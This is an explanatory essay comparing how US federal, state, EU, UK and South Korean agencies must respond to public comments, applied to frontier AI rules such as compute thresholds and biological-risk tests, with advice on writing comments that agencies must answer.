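The New York office may soon have to make rules on more subjects. At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

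The form of such a limit would determine whether DIGIT had to respond to public comments. A cap on all large developers would be a rule, and DIGIT would have to assess any evidence that the cap was too high, too low or aimed at the wrong activity. An order to one company, like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, would normally fall outside section 202. The company could sue over the order, but an outside laboratory that submitted evidence would have no right to a reply.

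### California: a strict procedure with little to apply it to

California has stricter rules than New York for responding to individual comments. Its Administrative Procedure Act gives the public at least 45 days to comment. Under section 11346.9 of the Government Code, the agency must then summarise each objection or recommendation directed at its proposal, and either explain how it changed the proposal in response or give reasons for making no change. Agencies may group repetitive comments and dismiss irrelevant ones as a group.

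A California agency must answer every objection that concerns its proposal, including insignificant ones that a federal agency could skip. The laboratory would therefore get an answer without having to show that its results would change the rule. So would a company that made twenty minor complaints about the definition of fine-tuning. The staff who wrote California's rules on automated decision-making had to answer minor objections of this kind.

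California also reviews an agency's responses to comments before a rule takes effect. The agency generally has a year from its original notice to submit its file, including the responses, to the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body that can send a rule back if the agency did not follow the procedure. A missed comment is therefore more likely to be caught in California before anyone has to sue. Anyone affected can also ask a court to declare a regulation invalid because the agency substantially failed to comply with the Act.

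Very little of this applies to frontier AI, however. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's law uses the same thresholds and borrows much of SB 53's language. But according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), SB 53 does not give the agency overseeing it broad power to make rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations designating equivalent federal reporting standards, but it has little other rulemaking power under the law.

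The laboratory could instead submit its evidence about the threshold to California's Department of Technology. SB 53 directs the department to review recent evidence each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend whether the legislature should update definitions such as "frontier model". The department must take account of input from academics, industry and others, but it need not answer each of them. California has the strictest duty to respond of any state, but it has mostly kept its frontier law outside that duty, so changes to the threshold will depend on persuading legislators.

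### Illinois and the federal challenge to state laws

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists as starting in 2027. A state agency making general rules under it would normally follow the Illinois Administrative Procedure Act, which relies more on review by legislators than on written answers to comments.

An Illinois agency must accept comments for at least 45 days and consider all of them. It then notifies the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, a panel of 12 legislators from both parties, and reports the changes it made and the issues that small businesses raised. The committee then has 45 days, which it can extend, to examine the rule. It can block a rule that it considers a serious threat to the public interest. The laboratory might get no published answer under this system, but it could take its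 results to the committee and ask a legislator to question the agency about them. That works better for commenters with political contacts than for a university group with none.

The federal government may try to remove all three state laws before these procedures have much effect. DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets for a challenge under President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI regulation. Spangler notes that the order announced a task force to sue over state laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court struck down the RAISE Act, DIGIT would lose its rulemaking power, and the public would lose the clearest route to a mandatory response to its comments on frontier AI rules.

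### The European Union: reasons for the law, but no reply to the comment

The European Union's treaties require consultation and stated reasons, but they do not require the reasons to address the comments received. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consult broadly with the parties concerned. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based and to refer to any opinions the treaties require, such as those of certain advisory committees. Public comments are not among these opinions. The Commission can therefore meet both duties by consulting the laboratory and then explaining its rule without mentioning the laboratory's results.

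The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines, last revised in 2021, call for 12 weeks of public consultation on major initiatives and four weeks of feedback on most drafts of secondary legislation. Officials should publish a factual summary of the responses to a public consultation within eight weeks of its close, and later explain how the consultation affected the proposal. On paper, the guidelines allow more time than US federal law requires, but they are internal instructions that the Commission wrote for itself, with exceptions for urgent cases.

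The EU's AI Act has a rule much like the example. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure and exactly the amount used to train the laboratory's smaller model. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can veto. Before adopting one, it must consult experts from the member states, and under its guidelines it would normally also publish the draft for four weeks of public feedback. The laboratory could submit its results then, but it would have no enforceable right to a reply. The code of practice for general-purpose models involved much longer exchanges with outsiders, but the code is voluntary.

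EU courts will annul an act that does not give adequate reasons, but they do not require an institution to address every argument put to it. They have also tolerated the Commission skipping preparatory steps. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the EU's highest court upheld a directive that tightened firearms controls even though the Commission had proposed it without a full impact assessment, because the legislators had enough other information. A private party can usually challenge a general measure in court only if the measure directly affects it, so a laboratory that merely disagreed with a threshold probably could not sue.

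Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, are easier to bring. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three urgent sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability rules, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had bypassed parts of its own procedure, including public consultation, and had not adequately justified the urgency. The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, and the finding did not cancel any of the proposals. The case shows that the Commission departs from its guidelines when it is in a hurry, which is also when a regulator is most likely to be dealing with frontier AI.

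### The United Kingdom: fair consultation, enforced by judges

English judges developed the rules on consultation, as the D.C. Circuit did with the duty to respond. The main test comes from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. A public body that consults must do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and it must allow them adequate time. It must also conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these Gunning criteria in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014).

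The duty to consider responses conscientiously does not require the UK government to publish an answer. In practice officials write one because it helps prove that they read the responses. Under the government's Consultation Principles, which have no legal force, departments should publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay. The consultation on the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation closed on June 21, 2023, and the response appeared in February 2024, more than seven months later.

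The Gunning criteria apply only once there is a consultation, and English law imposes no general duty to hold one. The duty arises if a statute requires a consultation, if officials have promised one or usually hold one, or, rarely, if going ahead without one would be conspicuously unfair. For example, ministers promised the "fullest public consultation" before reviving nuclear power, then issued a consultation paper that contained little on cost or waste. Greenpeace challenged the resulting decision, and the High Court declared it unlawful in 2007. The government consulted again and approved new nuclear power stations in January 2008.

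English law protects the fairness of a consultation more than the right to a response, and the nuclear case is a fair guide to what the laboratory could expect. If a British regulator consulted on the example rule without publishing the reasoning behind its threshold, or had clearly settled on the number beforehand, a court could cancel the rule. If the regulator read the laboratory's results and rejected them on rational grounds without publishing its reasons, the laboratory would probably lose. An American agency that did the same would be at serious risk of losing.

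### South Korea: a notice to each commenter

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The legislature left important details to an enforcement decree, a binding regulation issued by the President. One was which models are powerful enough to carry special safety duties, and the decree set that threshold at 10^26 operations. The Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree for comment from November 12 to December 22, 2025.

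Article 44 of Korea's Administrative Procedures Act required the ministry to reply. Anyone may submit an opinion on draft legislation that an agency has published, and the agency must tell the person who submitted it the result. None of the other systems described above requires the agency to report back to each commenter individually.

Article 44 requires the ministry to tell commenters how it dealt with their opinions, but it sets no deadline and does not specify how much the ministry must explain. A ministry could decline to examine the smaller model and tell the laboratory only that its proposal was not accepted.

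Enforcement is also difficult. Korean courts generally review a decree when someone challenges its application in a particular case, and a commenter who received no notice would not normally have such a case. A developer fined under the decree could challenge its legality, but would probably have a stronger argument that the decree exceeded the AI Basic Act than that officials had neglected a comment.

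### How the duties compare

| Jurisdiction | Must the agency reply? | To whom? | By when? | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Yes, to significant comments | The public | With the final rule | Yes, unless Congress has excluded review |
| New York | Yes, in an assessment of the issues and significant alternatives | The public | With a revised or final rule; proposals generally expire after 365 days | Yes |
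| California | Yes, to each objection or recommendation about the proposal | The public | Within a year of the notice | Yes, after a separate state office has checked the file |
| Illinois | It must consider comments and report on small-business issues | A committee of legislators | Before the committee's review | Yes, for skipped procedural steps |
| European Union | No, though internal guidelines call for a summary | The public | Eight weeks for the summary | Rarely; the Ombudsman can criticise |
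| United Kingdom | No, but it must conscientiously consider responses | Nobody in particular | 12 weeks, under non-binding principles | Yes, if the consultation was unfair |
| South Korea | Yes, with the result | Each commenter | No date in the Act | With difficulty |

New York currently offers the most to people commenting on frontier AI rules, because California's stricter duty applies to almost no such rules. A commenter who only wants some reply might prefer Korea. One who wants to stop a badly reasoned rule would be better off in an American court, or possibly an English one if the agency hid its evidence.

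### What governments do when nothing makes them reply

Governments have often consulted the public on AI through discussion papers and requests for information, which fall outside all of these duties. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three examples: Australia's 2023 paper on responsible AI, Colombia's consultation on a roadmap for ethical AI, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's February 2024 request for comment on open-weight models. It did not cover the EU, the UK or Korea.

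For each country, Aaronson and Moreno recorded how the government sought comments, what background it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad public and who answered. They also looked for evidence that officials had used the feedback. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, and academics sent 57.5% of the Colombian ones. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the governments had publicised its consultation widely enough, and that officials did not appear responsive to the people who took part.

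The finding about responsiveness is more useful than the one about turnout, because few people comment on technical policy anywhere and one laboratory with good data can matter more to a safety test than thousands of letters. Aaronson and Moreno chose their countries partly because all three published the comments they received, which some governments, such as Canada's, do not. If even these relatively open governments left commenters unsure whether anyone had used their evidence, others may well do worse.

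The evidence does not settle whether officials ignored the comments. Australia's government published an interim response in January 2024 that summarised what people had told it. In the United States, anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency advised against restrictions for the time being. Officials may have listened, or they may already have held the same view. The agency was not required to give commenters an explanation, so outsiders have little evidence of which is true.

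The study also cannot show that a legal duty to respond would have made officials more attentive, because none of the three consultations it covers had such a duty. A better test would compare how the same agency handles similar comments on a request for information and on a proposed rule. The New York office could eventually allow that comparison if it invites comments on its January agenda and later proposes a rule on the same subject.

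## Publish the evidence behind a proposed rule

An agency can answer every comment and still avoid serious criticism if nobody outside knows what evidence it used. Suppose the agency behind the example rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations because its staff had tested six models and only the two largest gave dangerous help. If the agency published only the threshold, the university laboratory could submit results from its own smaller model, but it could not point out flaws in how the staff had tested the other four. The agency could answer almost any objection by citing data that nobody outside could check.

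Federal courts expect an agency to disclose the important data behind a proposed rule early enough for people to comment on it. Lawyers call this the Portland Cement doctrine, after the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

### The cement tests

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust that new cement kilns could emit to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It justified the limit with tests at existing plants. But the document it published with the proposal did not identify the plant where the one successful test took place or explain the testers' methods. Manufacturers received those details in April 1972, four months after the EPA issued the final rule.

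One of them gave the details to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed emission controls for cement plants. The EPA's contractor had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton at a plant in Pennsylvania. Striker concluded that the contractor had sampled the emissions badly and that the true figure was about 0.404. If he was right, the plant that was supposed to show that the limit was achievable had exceeded it by about a third.

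The court sent the case back so that the EPA could consider Striker's analysis, but the agency only added it to the file. In 1973 the judges sent the case back again and told the EPA to answer him. They wrote that an agency should not make rules from data that are, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency", and that it should generally disclose the basis for a rule when proposing it. If a tight statutory deadline makes that impossible, the agency should release the information as it becomes available. An AI regulator might need that exception often, because developers are likely to release new models while it is still taking comments.

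### The radio studies

The FCC, the federal communications regulator, tested the limits of the doctrine in a dispute over broadband sent through power lines, which leak radio signals. In 2004 it issued a rule allowing the technology with some safeguards. The American Radio Relay League, which represents amateur radio operators, feared the leaks would drown out its members' signals.

In *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule for which the FCC had relied partly on five field studies by its own engineers. The FCC had put the studies in the public file only after issuing the rule, and had blacked out parts it said it had not relied on. The judges read those parts in private and found staff recommendations and analysis of the studies' methods. They held that the FCC could not rely on a study while hiding the parts that might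 contain contrary evidence. They sent the rule back and ordered the FCC to take comments on the full studies.

The judges also faulted the FCC's assumption that the leaked signals drop by 40 decibels, a hundredfold fall in strength, for every tenfold increase in distance. The League had submitted three British studies suggesting a drop nearer 20 decibels, a tenfold fall, but the FCC had dismissed them in one sentence.

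The League, also known as ARRL, obtained the full studies a year later through a new freedom of information request. According to ARRL (2009), the FCC had deleted a note that emissions in Allentown, Pennsylvania, showed no noticeable decay 230 metres from the coupler, the device that feeds the signal into the line. The note also described the line as "not a point source". This is relevant to the disputed assumption because a signal from a long line generally fades more slowly than one from a single point. ARRL had won the case and chose which passages to publicise, but this one shows why an agency should not decide alone which parts of a study the public needs.

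The doctrine covers only studies that the agency relied on, so staff can keep a study out of the file by not using it. The challenger must also show that it had something useful to say about the missing material. Courts do not require agencies to obtain the raw data behind every outside study they cite. An AI agency that had seen only a developer's summary of its test results might therefore have less to disclose than one that had asked for the full results.

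An agency that does hold the data has much less freedom to withhold it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had in effect banned cords on custom-made blinds because young children can strangle themselves in them. It had estimated the benefits from reports of 209 deaths and near-misses, but withheld the reports to protect families' privacy. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit said the Commission should have removed the sensitive details and published the rest, and cancelled the rule partly for this reason.

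### Kavanaugh's objection

Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, agreed that the FCC had to release the studies, but only because earlier decisions bound him. He wrote that the Portland Cement doctrine "cannot be squared with the text" of section 553, which does not mention data, or with *Vermont Yankee*. He also complained that procedures invented by judges had slowed rulemaking and kept agencies from responding quickly to emerging issues.

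The majority answered that it was interpreting the right to comment in section 553, and that *Vermont Yankee* concerned procedures with no basis in any statute. Levin notes that courts have sometimes defended disclosure, like the duty to respond, as a way to make "consideration" meaningful.

Kavanaugh's reading of the statute's words is stronger. But even if the Supreme Court adopted his view, agencies could not keep their data entirely secret. Judge Tatel pointed out in the same case that section 706 requires courts to review "the whole record", which includes the studies an agency relied on. This review happens after someone sues, however, so the laboratory might not see the tests behind the example rule until the rule was final.

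### When the final rule differs from the proposal

Comments would be pointless if an agency could not change its proposal, but people also need a fair chance to comment on the final rule. Courts therefore require that rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people should have anticipated that the change was possible.

In the window-blind case, the Commission revised its estimates of costs and benefits between the proposal and the final rule, and the manufacturers objected that they had not seen the new figures. The court rejected this complaint because the proposal had listed the main uncertainties and suggested that the cost estimate might rise. A final rule can even reverse the proposal. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed to extend wage protections to certain home-care workers, then exempted them in the final rule. The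 Supreme Court upheld the rule, and the justices thought it foreseeable that the department might decide against its own proposal.

Suppose the laboratory persuaded the agency to lower the example rule's threshold to 10^25 operations. Developers of models between the two thresholds could object that they had no reason to comment on a rule that did not cover them. The agency would be safer if it had asked in its proposal whether the threshold should be lower and named a range of possible thresholds. Otherwise it should publish the new threshold and take comments again. Proposing a very broad range of rules would not solve the problem, because commenters would have little to examine.

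### What an agency could publish about a biological test

None of the missing information in these cases was dangerous. The FCC did not claim that releasing its engineers' notes would harm anyone, and the court noted that the agency had raised no other confidentiality concern. By contrast, the results behind the example rule might include answers that could help someone make a weapon, questions the government has classified, or scores a developer regards as a trade secret. Publishing the questions could also ruin the test, because developers could train their models on them.

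An agency could still publish a good deal:

| Part of the biological test | Could the agency publish it? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design, including the comparison group | Yes | Whether the test measures the model's help or just information that is easy to find |
| Scoring method and pass mark | Yes, without the answer key | Whether a small change in scoring would change which models fail |
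| Sample size | Yes | Whether the result could be due to chance |
| Error rates | Yes | How often harmless models fail and dangerous ones pass |
| Questions | No | Whether the questions are accurate and relevant |
| Model answers | No | Whether the graders marked them correctly |

A statistician can spot some weak tests from the statistics alone. Suppose, in another invented example, that 60 volunteers attempted a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Of the 30 who used the model, 12 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 30 who worked without it. The gap is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 3 to plus 43. Without seeing any of the instructions, a statistician could tell the agency that the trial had not ruled out chance. But nobody could tell from these figures whether the graders had used a faulty answer key.

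Trade secrets are easier to deal with than hazards. Officials can commit a crime by revealing a company's confidential data without legal authority, but Congress can authorize the disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that a company had no right to compensation for disclosures that the law already allowed when the company submitted its data. Congress could therefore state in advance that developers' scores on the biological test would be public, though the questions would still be unsafe to publish.

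### How the nuclear regulator kept a threat secret

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar conflict after September 11, 2001. Its rules contain a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to fight off. The Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) describes how the Commission strengthened plant security through non-public orders in 2002 and 2003. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued with a California anti-nuclear group, arguing that the Commission had changed its rule without public comment. Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups' Court Case* (2004) credits the lawsuit with forcing the Commission to hold a public rulemaking. Congress also ordered a revision of the rule in 2005.

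The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) publicly set out the kinds of attack that plants must prepare for, such as several groups entering at different points, suicide attackers, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The Commission put details such as the attackers' specific weapons in separate documents that only people with clearance and a need to know could read. It received 919 comments, mostly from individuals.

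Several commenters objected that the real basis for the rule was in the secret documents. They also complained that the Commission had shown drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, during the comment period. New Jersey and Illinois had also seen the drafts. The Commission replied that the documents were guidance with no legal force, and that the public text was enough to comment on. It said it had shared the drafts to help plants plan their defences, and had not received or considered any secret comments on the rule.

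Public comments improved the public text of the rule. Some commenters pointed out that a requirement to defend against "one or more teams" might let a plant prepare for only one, and the Commission rewrote it to require defences against both a single group and several. But the public could not properly debate how many attackers plants should prepare for, because the Commission did not publish the number it had chosen. When commenters proposed at least 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, the Commission replied that government reports disagreed on whether to count the hijackings as one attack or four, and that it had carried out a significant statistical analysis.

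Industry commenters also complained that the secret details drove the design of plants' defences and that the Commission could change them without asking anyone. The Commission's reply is weak on this point, because a plant would have been unwise to ignore the documents even if they were not legally binding. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in 2009, but the case was about air attacks and environmental review, so the court did not decide whether the secrecy was lawful.

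An AI agency that copied this approach could publish the 10^26 threshold and a general duty to prevent dangerous help with biology, but put the pass mark in classified guidance. The laboratory could still challenge the threshold but could not tell whether the pass mark was sensible. The pass mark would be better in the public rule, because knowing it would not help anyone make a weapon.

### Ways to check evidence that has to stay secret

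The simplest option is a redacted summary. It is quick to produce, and everyone can read it, as with the documents that New York's RAISE Act lets developers redact before publishing. But the public must trust whoever made the redactions. The FCC, for example, redacted doubts that its own engineers had raised. To reduce this risk, an agency could have an outsider check the full version and confirm that it removed only hazardous details.

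A protective order lets critics see more of the evidence, because people who sign one can read confidential material but must not reveal it. In a later rulemaking on the data lines that companies sell to businesses, the FCC let outside lawyers and economists analyse confidential market data this way through a secure system. For the example rule, this would suit developers' scores better than pathogen details, which a signed promise may not protect well enough. It would also favour large companies, because a university laboratory may have no lawyer to apply for access.

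Outside experts with security clearances could examine the actual questions and answers. In 2008 a National Academies committee published a review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, parts of which were classified. The committee concluded that the department should not use the assessment in its existing form, partly because the assessment treated terrorists' choices as chance events. A review like this can find errors that a redacted summary would not reveal, but the public has to take the experts' word for them. Few people have both the biological knowledge and the clearance, and some of them will already work for the agency or a developer. The agency should publish the reviewers' conclusions, including any disagreements, during the comment period so that others can respond.

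A second laboratory could check the agency's results by repeating the tests, without making the questions public. If it used the same questions, it could catch careless testing of the kind Striker alleged, but it would repeat any flaws in the questions. It would learn more by writing its own questions to fit the published design. Either approach would take time and need access to the models, which developers might not grant unless the law required it. Replication probably offers the most scrutiny for the least danger, but cleared reviewers would still have to judge whether the questions measured the right thing.

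These options all assume the laboratory is free to publish its own results. Mark and Scher discuss proposals to let the government classify AI research done outside government, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act's controls on nuclear secrets. Under such a law, the laboratory might need permission to put its evidence in a public docket. They expect the First Amendment to be a serious obstacle, because the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

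## Submit evidence that the agency has to answer

Once an agency publishes the evidence behind a proposal, the public has until the comment deadline to challenge it. The agency has to respond only to significant comments, so a researcher with a relevant finding needs to know what courts mean by "significant" and how to write a comment that meets that standard.

### The test of significance

To decide which comments an agency must answer, courts often start with a footnote in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a D.C. Circuit case about limits on what pay-television channels could show. Under the footnote, which Kochan quotes in full, an agency must answer a comment that is relevant to its decision and would require a change in the proposed rule if accepted. The commenter must also give a factual or policy basis for the point and not merely speculate.

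Relevance depends on the agency's reason for the rule. In *American Mining Congress v. EPA* (1992), mining companies complained that the EPA had ignored comments about the small number of inactive mines. The Ninth Circuit held that the number was irrelevant because the EPA was concerned with whether water draining from those mines was likely to be contaminated. Similarly, if the agency behind the example rule is worried about how dangerous each large model is, it need not answer a comment that only a few companies train such models.

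Whether a comment would change the rule can depend on how heavily the agency relied on the point the comment criticises. Kochan describes *FBME Bank v. Lew* (2016), in which the Treasury Department's financial-crimes office had tried to cut a foreign bank off from the US banking system. The bank criticised the office's analysis of suspicious transaction reports, and a federal district court held that the office had to answer because accepting the criticism would probably have changed the rule. The court did not require the office to answer some other criticisms in more detail, because they concerned matters that had played no meaningful part in its decision. A researcher with limited time should therefore concentrate on the evidence the agency used to choose its threshold or test.

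Scholars disagree about how demanding the test should be. Daniel Deacon suggests asking whether the comment might have affected the agency's thinking in any way. Levin objects that "might" is a very low bar, and that officials know better than judges what could have persuaded them. He would instead ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take the comment into account.

### Comments that an agency can ignore

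According to Levin, courts have had little trouble excusing agencies from answering comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document.

In *Northside Sanitary Landfill v. Thomas* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that a company had forfeited its objections by failing to give the EPA proper notice of them in time. The EPA had put the company's Indiana landfill on its national list of hazardous waste sites. The company had sent the agency hundreds of pages of documents without explaining how they undermined the decision. A laboratory that attached its complete test logs to a one-line objection would risk forfeiting that objection in the same way.

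In *Public Citizen v. FAA* (1993), a case about standards for airport security staff, the D.C. Circuit repeated that agencies need not answer purely speculative comments. For the example rule, a speculative comment might be a prediction that small models will soon be as dangerous as large ones, with no test or argument to support it.

*CTS Corp. v. EPA* (2014) concerned another contaminated site, a former electronics plant in North Carolina. The D.C. Circuit did not require the EPA to answer a point that the company had buried in a lengthy filing. If a developer put a serious criticism of the biological test on page 143 of a 200-page submission and mentioned it nowhere else, the agency might not have to answer it.

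Commenters can fix obscure or buried points by rewriting them, but it is harder to predict whether a court will consider a clear and prominent comment significant.

### One letter, two courts

Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the same letter from the New York Landmarks Conservancy, a preservation group. The letter concerned conservation easements, which permanently restrict how an owner may use land. An owner who donates an easement to a charity can claim a tax deduction if the conservation purpose is "protected in perpetuity".

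In 1983 the Treasury Department proposed a rule for cases in which a court ends a conservation easement because conservation has become impossible or impractical. The charity holding the easement would receive a share of the money from any sale of the land, equal to the easement's share of the land's value at the time of the gift. If the easement was worth $25,000 and the land $100,000, the charity would receive 25% of the sale price.

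The Conservancy pointed out that the owner might build on the land after making the gift. If the owner added a house worth $300,000, for example, the charity would receive $75,000 of its value. The Conservancy gave its own numerical example, called the result a windfall for the charity, and warned that this would discourage donors. It recommended that Treasury delete the provision or at least revise it.

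Treasury received more than 700 pages of comments from 90 organisations and individuals. Thirteen of them discussed this provision, and only the Conservancy raised the problem of later improvements. When Treasury issued the final rule in 1986, it said it had considered all comments but did not mention the Conservancy's point.

Decades later, the Internal Revenue Service refused deductions to owners whose agreements let them keep the value of their improvements. David Hewitt, who raised cattle in Alabama, and Oakbrook Land Holdings, which had donated an easement on 106 acres near Chattanooga, challenged the rule in separate appeals courts.

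In *Hewitt v. Commissioner* (2021), Judge Lagoa wrote for a unanimous Eleventh Circuit panel that Treasury should have answered the Conservancy. Treasury had said that its proposal reflected the policy decisions in Congress's committee reports, which Lagoa read as aiming to encourage donations. The Conservancy had argued that the formula would discourage them and had identified the flaw responsible. Lagoa also relied on *Lloyd Noland Hospital v. Heckler* (1985), a case about a Medicare rule in which the government had used a study whose authors warned against generalising from its limited data, and had failed to answer comments that the study was unreliable.

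The Sixth Circuit disagreed less than three months later, in an opinion reprinted in the appendix to Oakbrook Land Holdings' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2022), an unsuccessful request for the Supreme Court to hear the case. The majority thought that Treasury had to work out how to protect the conservation purpose after a court had ended the easement, and that the Conservancy had left it to guess whether the formula did so. The majority also noted that the warning about donors rested on undisclosed anecdotal evidence. A third judge agreed with the result for other reasons but thought that *Hewitt* had decided this issue correctly.

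The courts mainly disagreed about the purpose of the rule. The Eleventh Circuit's approach seems better, because Treasury had cited the committee reports as a basis for its proposal. Oakbrook Land Holdings also made a good point that if only comments about a rule's main purpose were significant, the FDA could have ignored the whitefish processor's warning that the heat would ruin its fish, since that warning had nothing to do with preventing botulism. The Sixth Circuit replied that the FDA wanted fish people could safely eat, and that making the fish inedible did not advance that goal.

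The Tax Court had upheld the rule in 2020, partly because the Conservancy had not suggested how to treat improvements. *Conservation Easement Proceeds Rule Held Invalid by Tax Court* reports that in 2024 Judge Jones announced that the court would follow *Hewitt* instead of its own *Oakbrook* decision. The Sixth Circuit's ruling still stands in the four states that circuit covers.

A commenter can prepare for either approach by explaining how the finding bears on the agency's stated purpose, supporting any prediction with evidence, and proposing different wording. The number of commenters and the length of their comments matter less. Judge Toro, who thought in 2020 that Treasury should have answered, noted that an agency must respond to a significant point even if only one commenter makes it briefly. Detail is still safer, since Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Ohio v. EPA* about whether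 an objection had been specific enough.

### A weak comment and a strong one

Suppose clause 4(a) of the example rule applies the biological test to "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations". In its proposal, the agency says it expects smaller models to give little dangerous help. It would treat a model as dangerous if it answered more than 50% of the test questions correctly.

One commenter writes, "Compute thresholds are a crude measure of risk, and the agency should reconsider them." The commenter does not identify a dangerous model that the threshold misses or suggest a better measure. The agency probably does not have to reply, because it could accept the criticism and still keep the rule on the grounds that a crude measure may be the best one available.

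The other commenter is a researcher who has written 1,000 harmless questions to fit the agency's published test design. The researcher has put them to three models, one of which was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and so falls below the threshold. This invented comment is much harder to ignore:

| Line of the comment | Why the line matters |
|---|---|
| "This comment concerns clause 4(a), which requires the biological test only above 10^26 operations." | Officials can see which provision is at issue. |
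| "The agency chose this threshold because it expects smaller models to give little dangerous help." | The researcher connects the finding to the agency's own reason for the clause, which the Sixth Circuit thought the Conservancy had failed to do. |
| "A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations answered 61% of the questions correctly. Two models above the threshold answered 62% and 60%." | The agency cannot dismiss a test result as speculation, and this one contradicts its reason for the threshold. |
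| "All three models exceed the proposed limit of 50%." | The mistake has consequences. The smaller model would fail the test, but clause 4(a) excuses its developer from running it. |
| "Appendix A contains the method, the scores and the scoring code. Agency staff may examine the questions in confidence." | The agency can check the result. |
| "The agency should replace 'more than 10^26' with '10^25 or more'." | Accepting the comment would change the rule, and the agency has a specific alternative to adopt or reject. |

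The numbers support the claim. The gap between 61% and 62% could easily be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 5 to plus 3 percentage points. The smaller model's score has an interval of about 58% to 64%, so it is clearly above the 50% limit.

The agency could still keep its threshold by arguing, as it could with the laboratory's results, that the model's training data was unusual or that a lower threshold would burden harmless models. It could also argue that the researcher's questions were easier than its own. The researcher can prepare for these replies by describing the model's training data and estimating how many more models the lower threshold would cover. If the agency has published scores for a model, the researcher could also test that model on the new questions. Similar scores would suggest that the two sets of questions are about equally hard.

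### Filing before the deadline

An agency can usually disregard comments that arrive late, so a researcher should file a short, complete comment on time rather than wait for a polished paper. Kochan notes that comments can take almost any form, including letters, emails and postcards. The first page should state the finding, the clause it concerns and the proposed change. If there is an appendix, the researcher should explain what it proves.

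Preliminary results are still worth submitting if the researcher states their limits. A result from 200 questions has more than twice the margin of error of a result from 1,000, but it is much better than an unsupported assertion. If more data are coming, the researcher can say when in the comment and ask the agency to extend the deadline, though the agency may refuse.

Dockets are public, so a researcher should keep dangerous questions and model answers out of the comment. The notice of proposed rulemaking normally names an official whom commenters can ask about confidential submissions. The comment should still include the scores and conclusions, because other commenters cannot support a finding they have not seen, and the agency may be unable to discuss confidential evidence openly in its response.

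Researchers whose results support a proposal should file comments too. Kochan points out that an agency can use supportive comments to defend its rule in court. Without them, the agency may hear mainly from opponents and weaken the proposal. If it abandons the 10^26 threshold, researchers who submitted evidence for that threshold can more easily demand an explanation.

### What people submit on AI

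Most people who comment on AI policy do not submit anything like the strong example. In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined the evidence that commenters cite in 40 federal dockets at ten agencies. They chose dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets had received 13,698 comments.

Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments less than two pages long, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. They used an AI model to extract the citations, after testing it on 101 documents they had marked by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

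Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, governments 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Individuals cited about 40% fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, a broad category that included news stories, company blogs and technical reports.

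Preprints, papers that had not completed peer review when cited, made up 41.9% of the research citations. Reliance on preprints did not differ significantly between types of commenter after accounting for differences between individual organisations. The legal test does not require peer review, so a researcher with a recent result need not wait for a journal to publish it. An agency may reasonably give less weight to an unreviewed result, which is another reason to supply the data.

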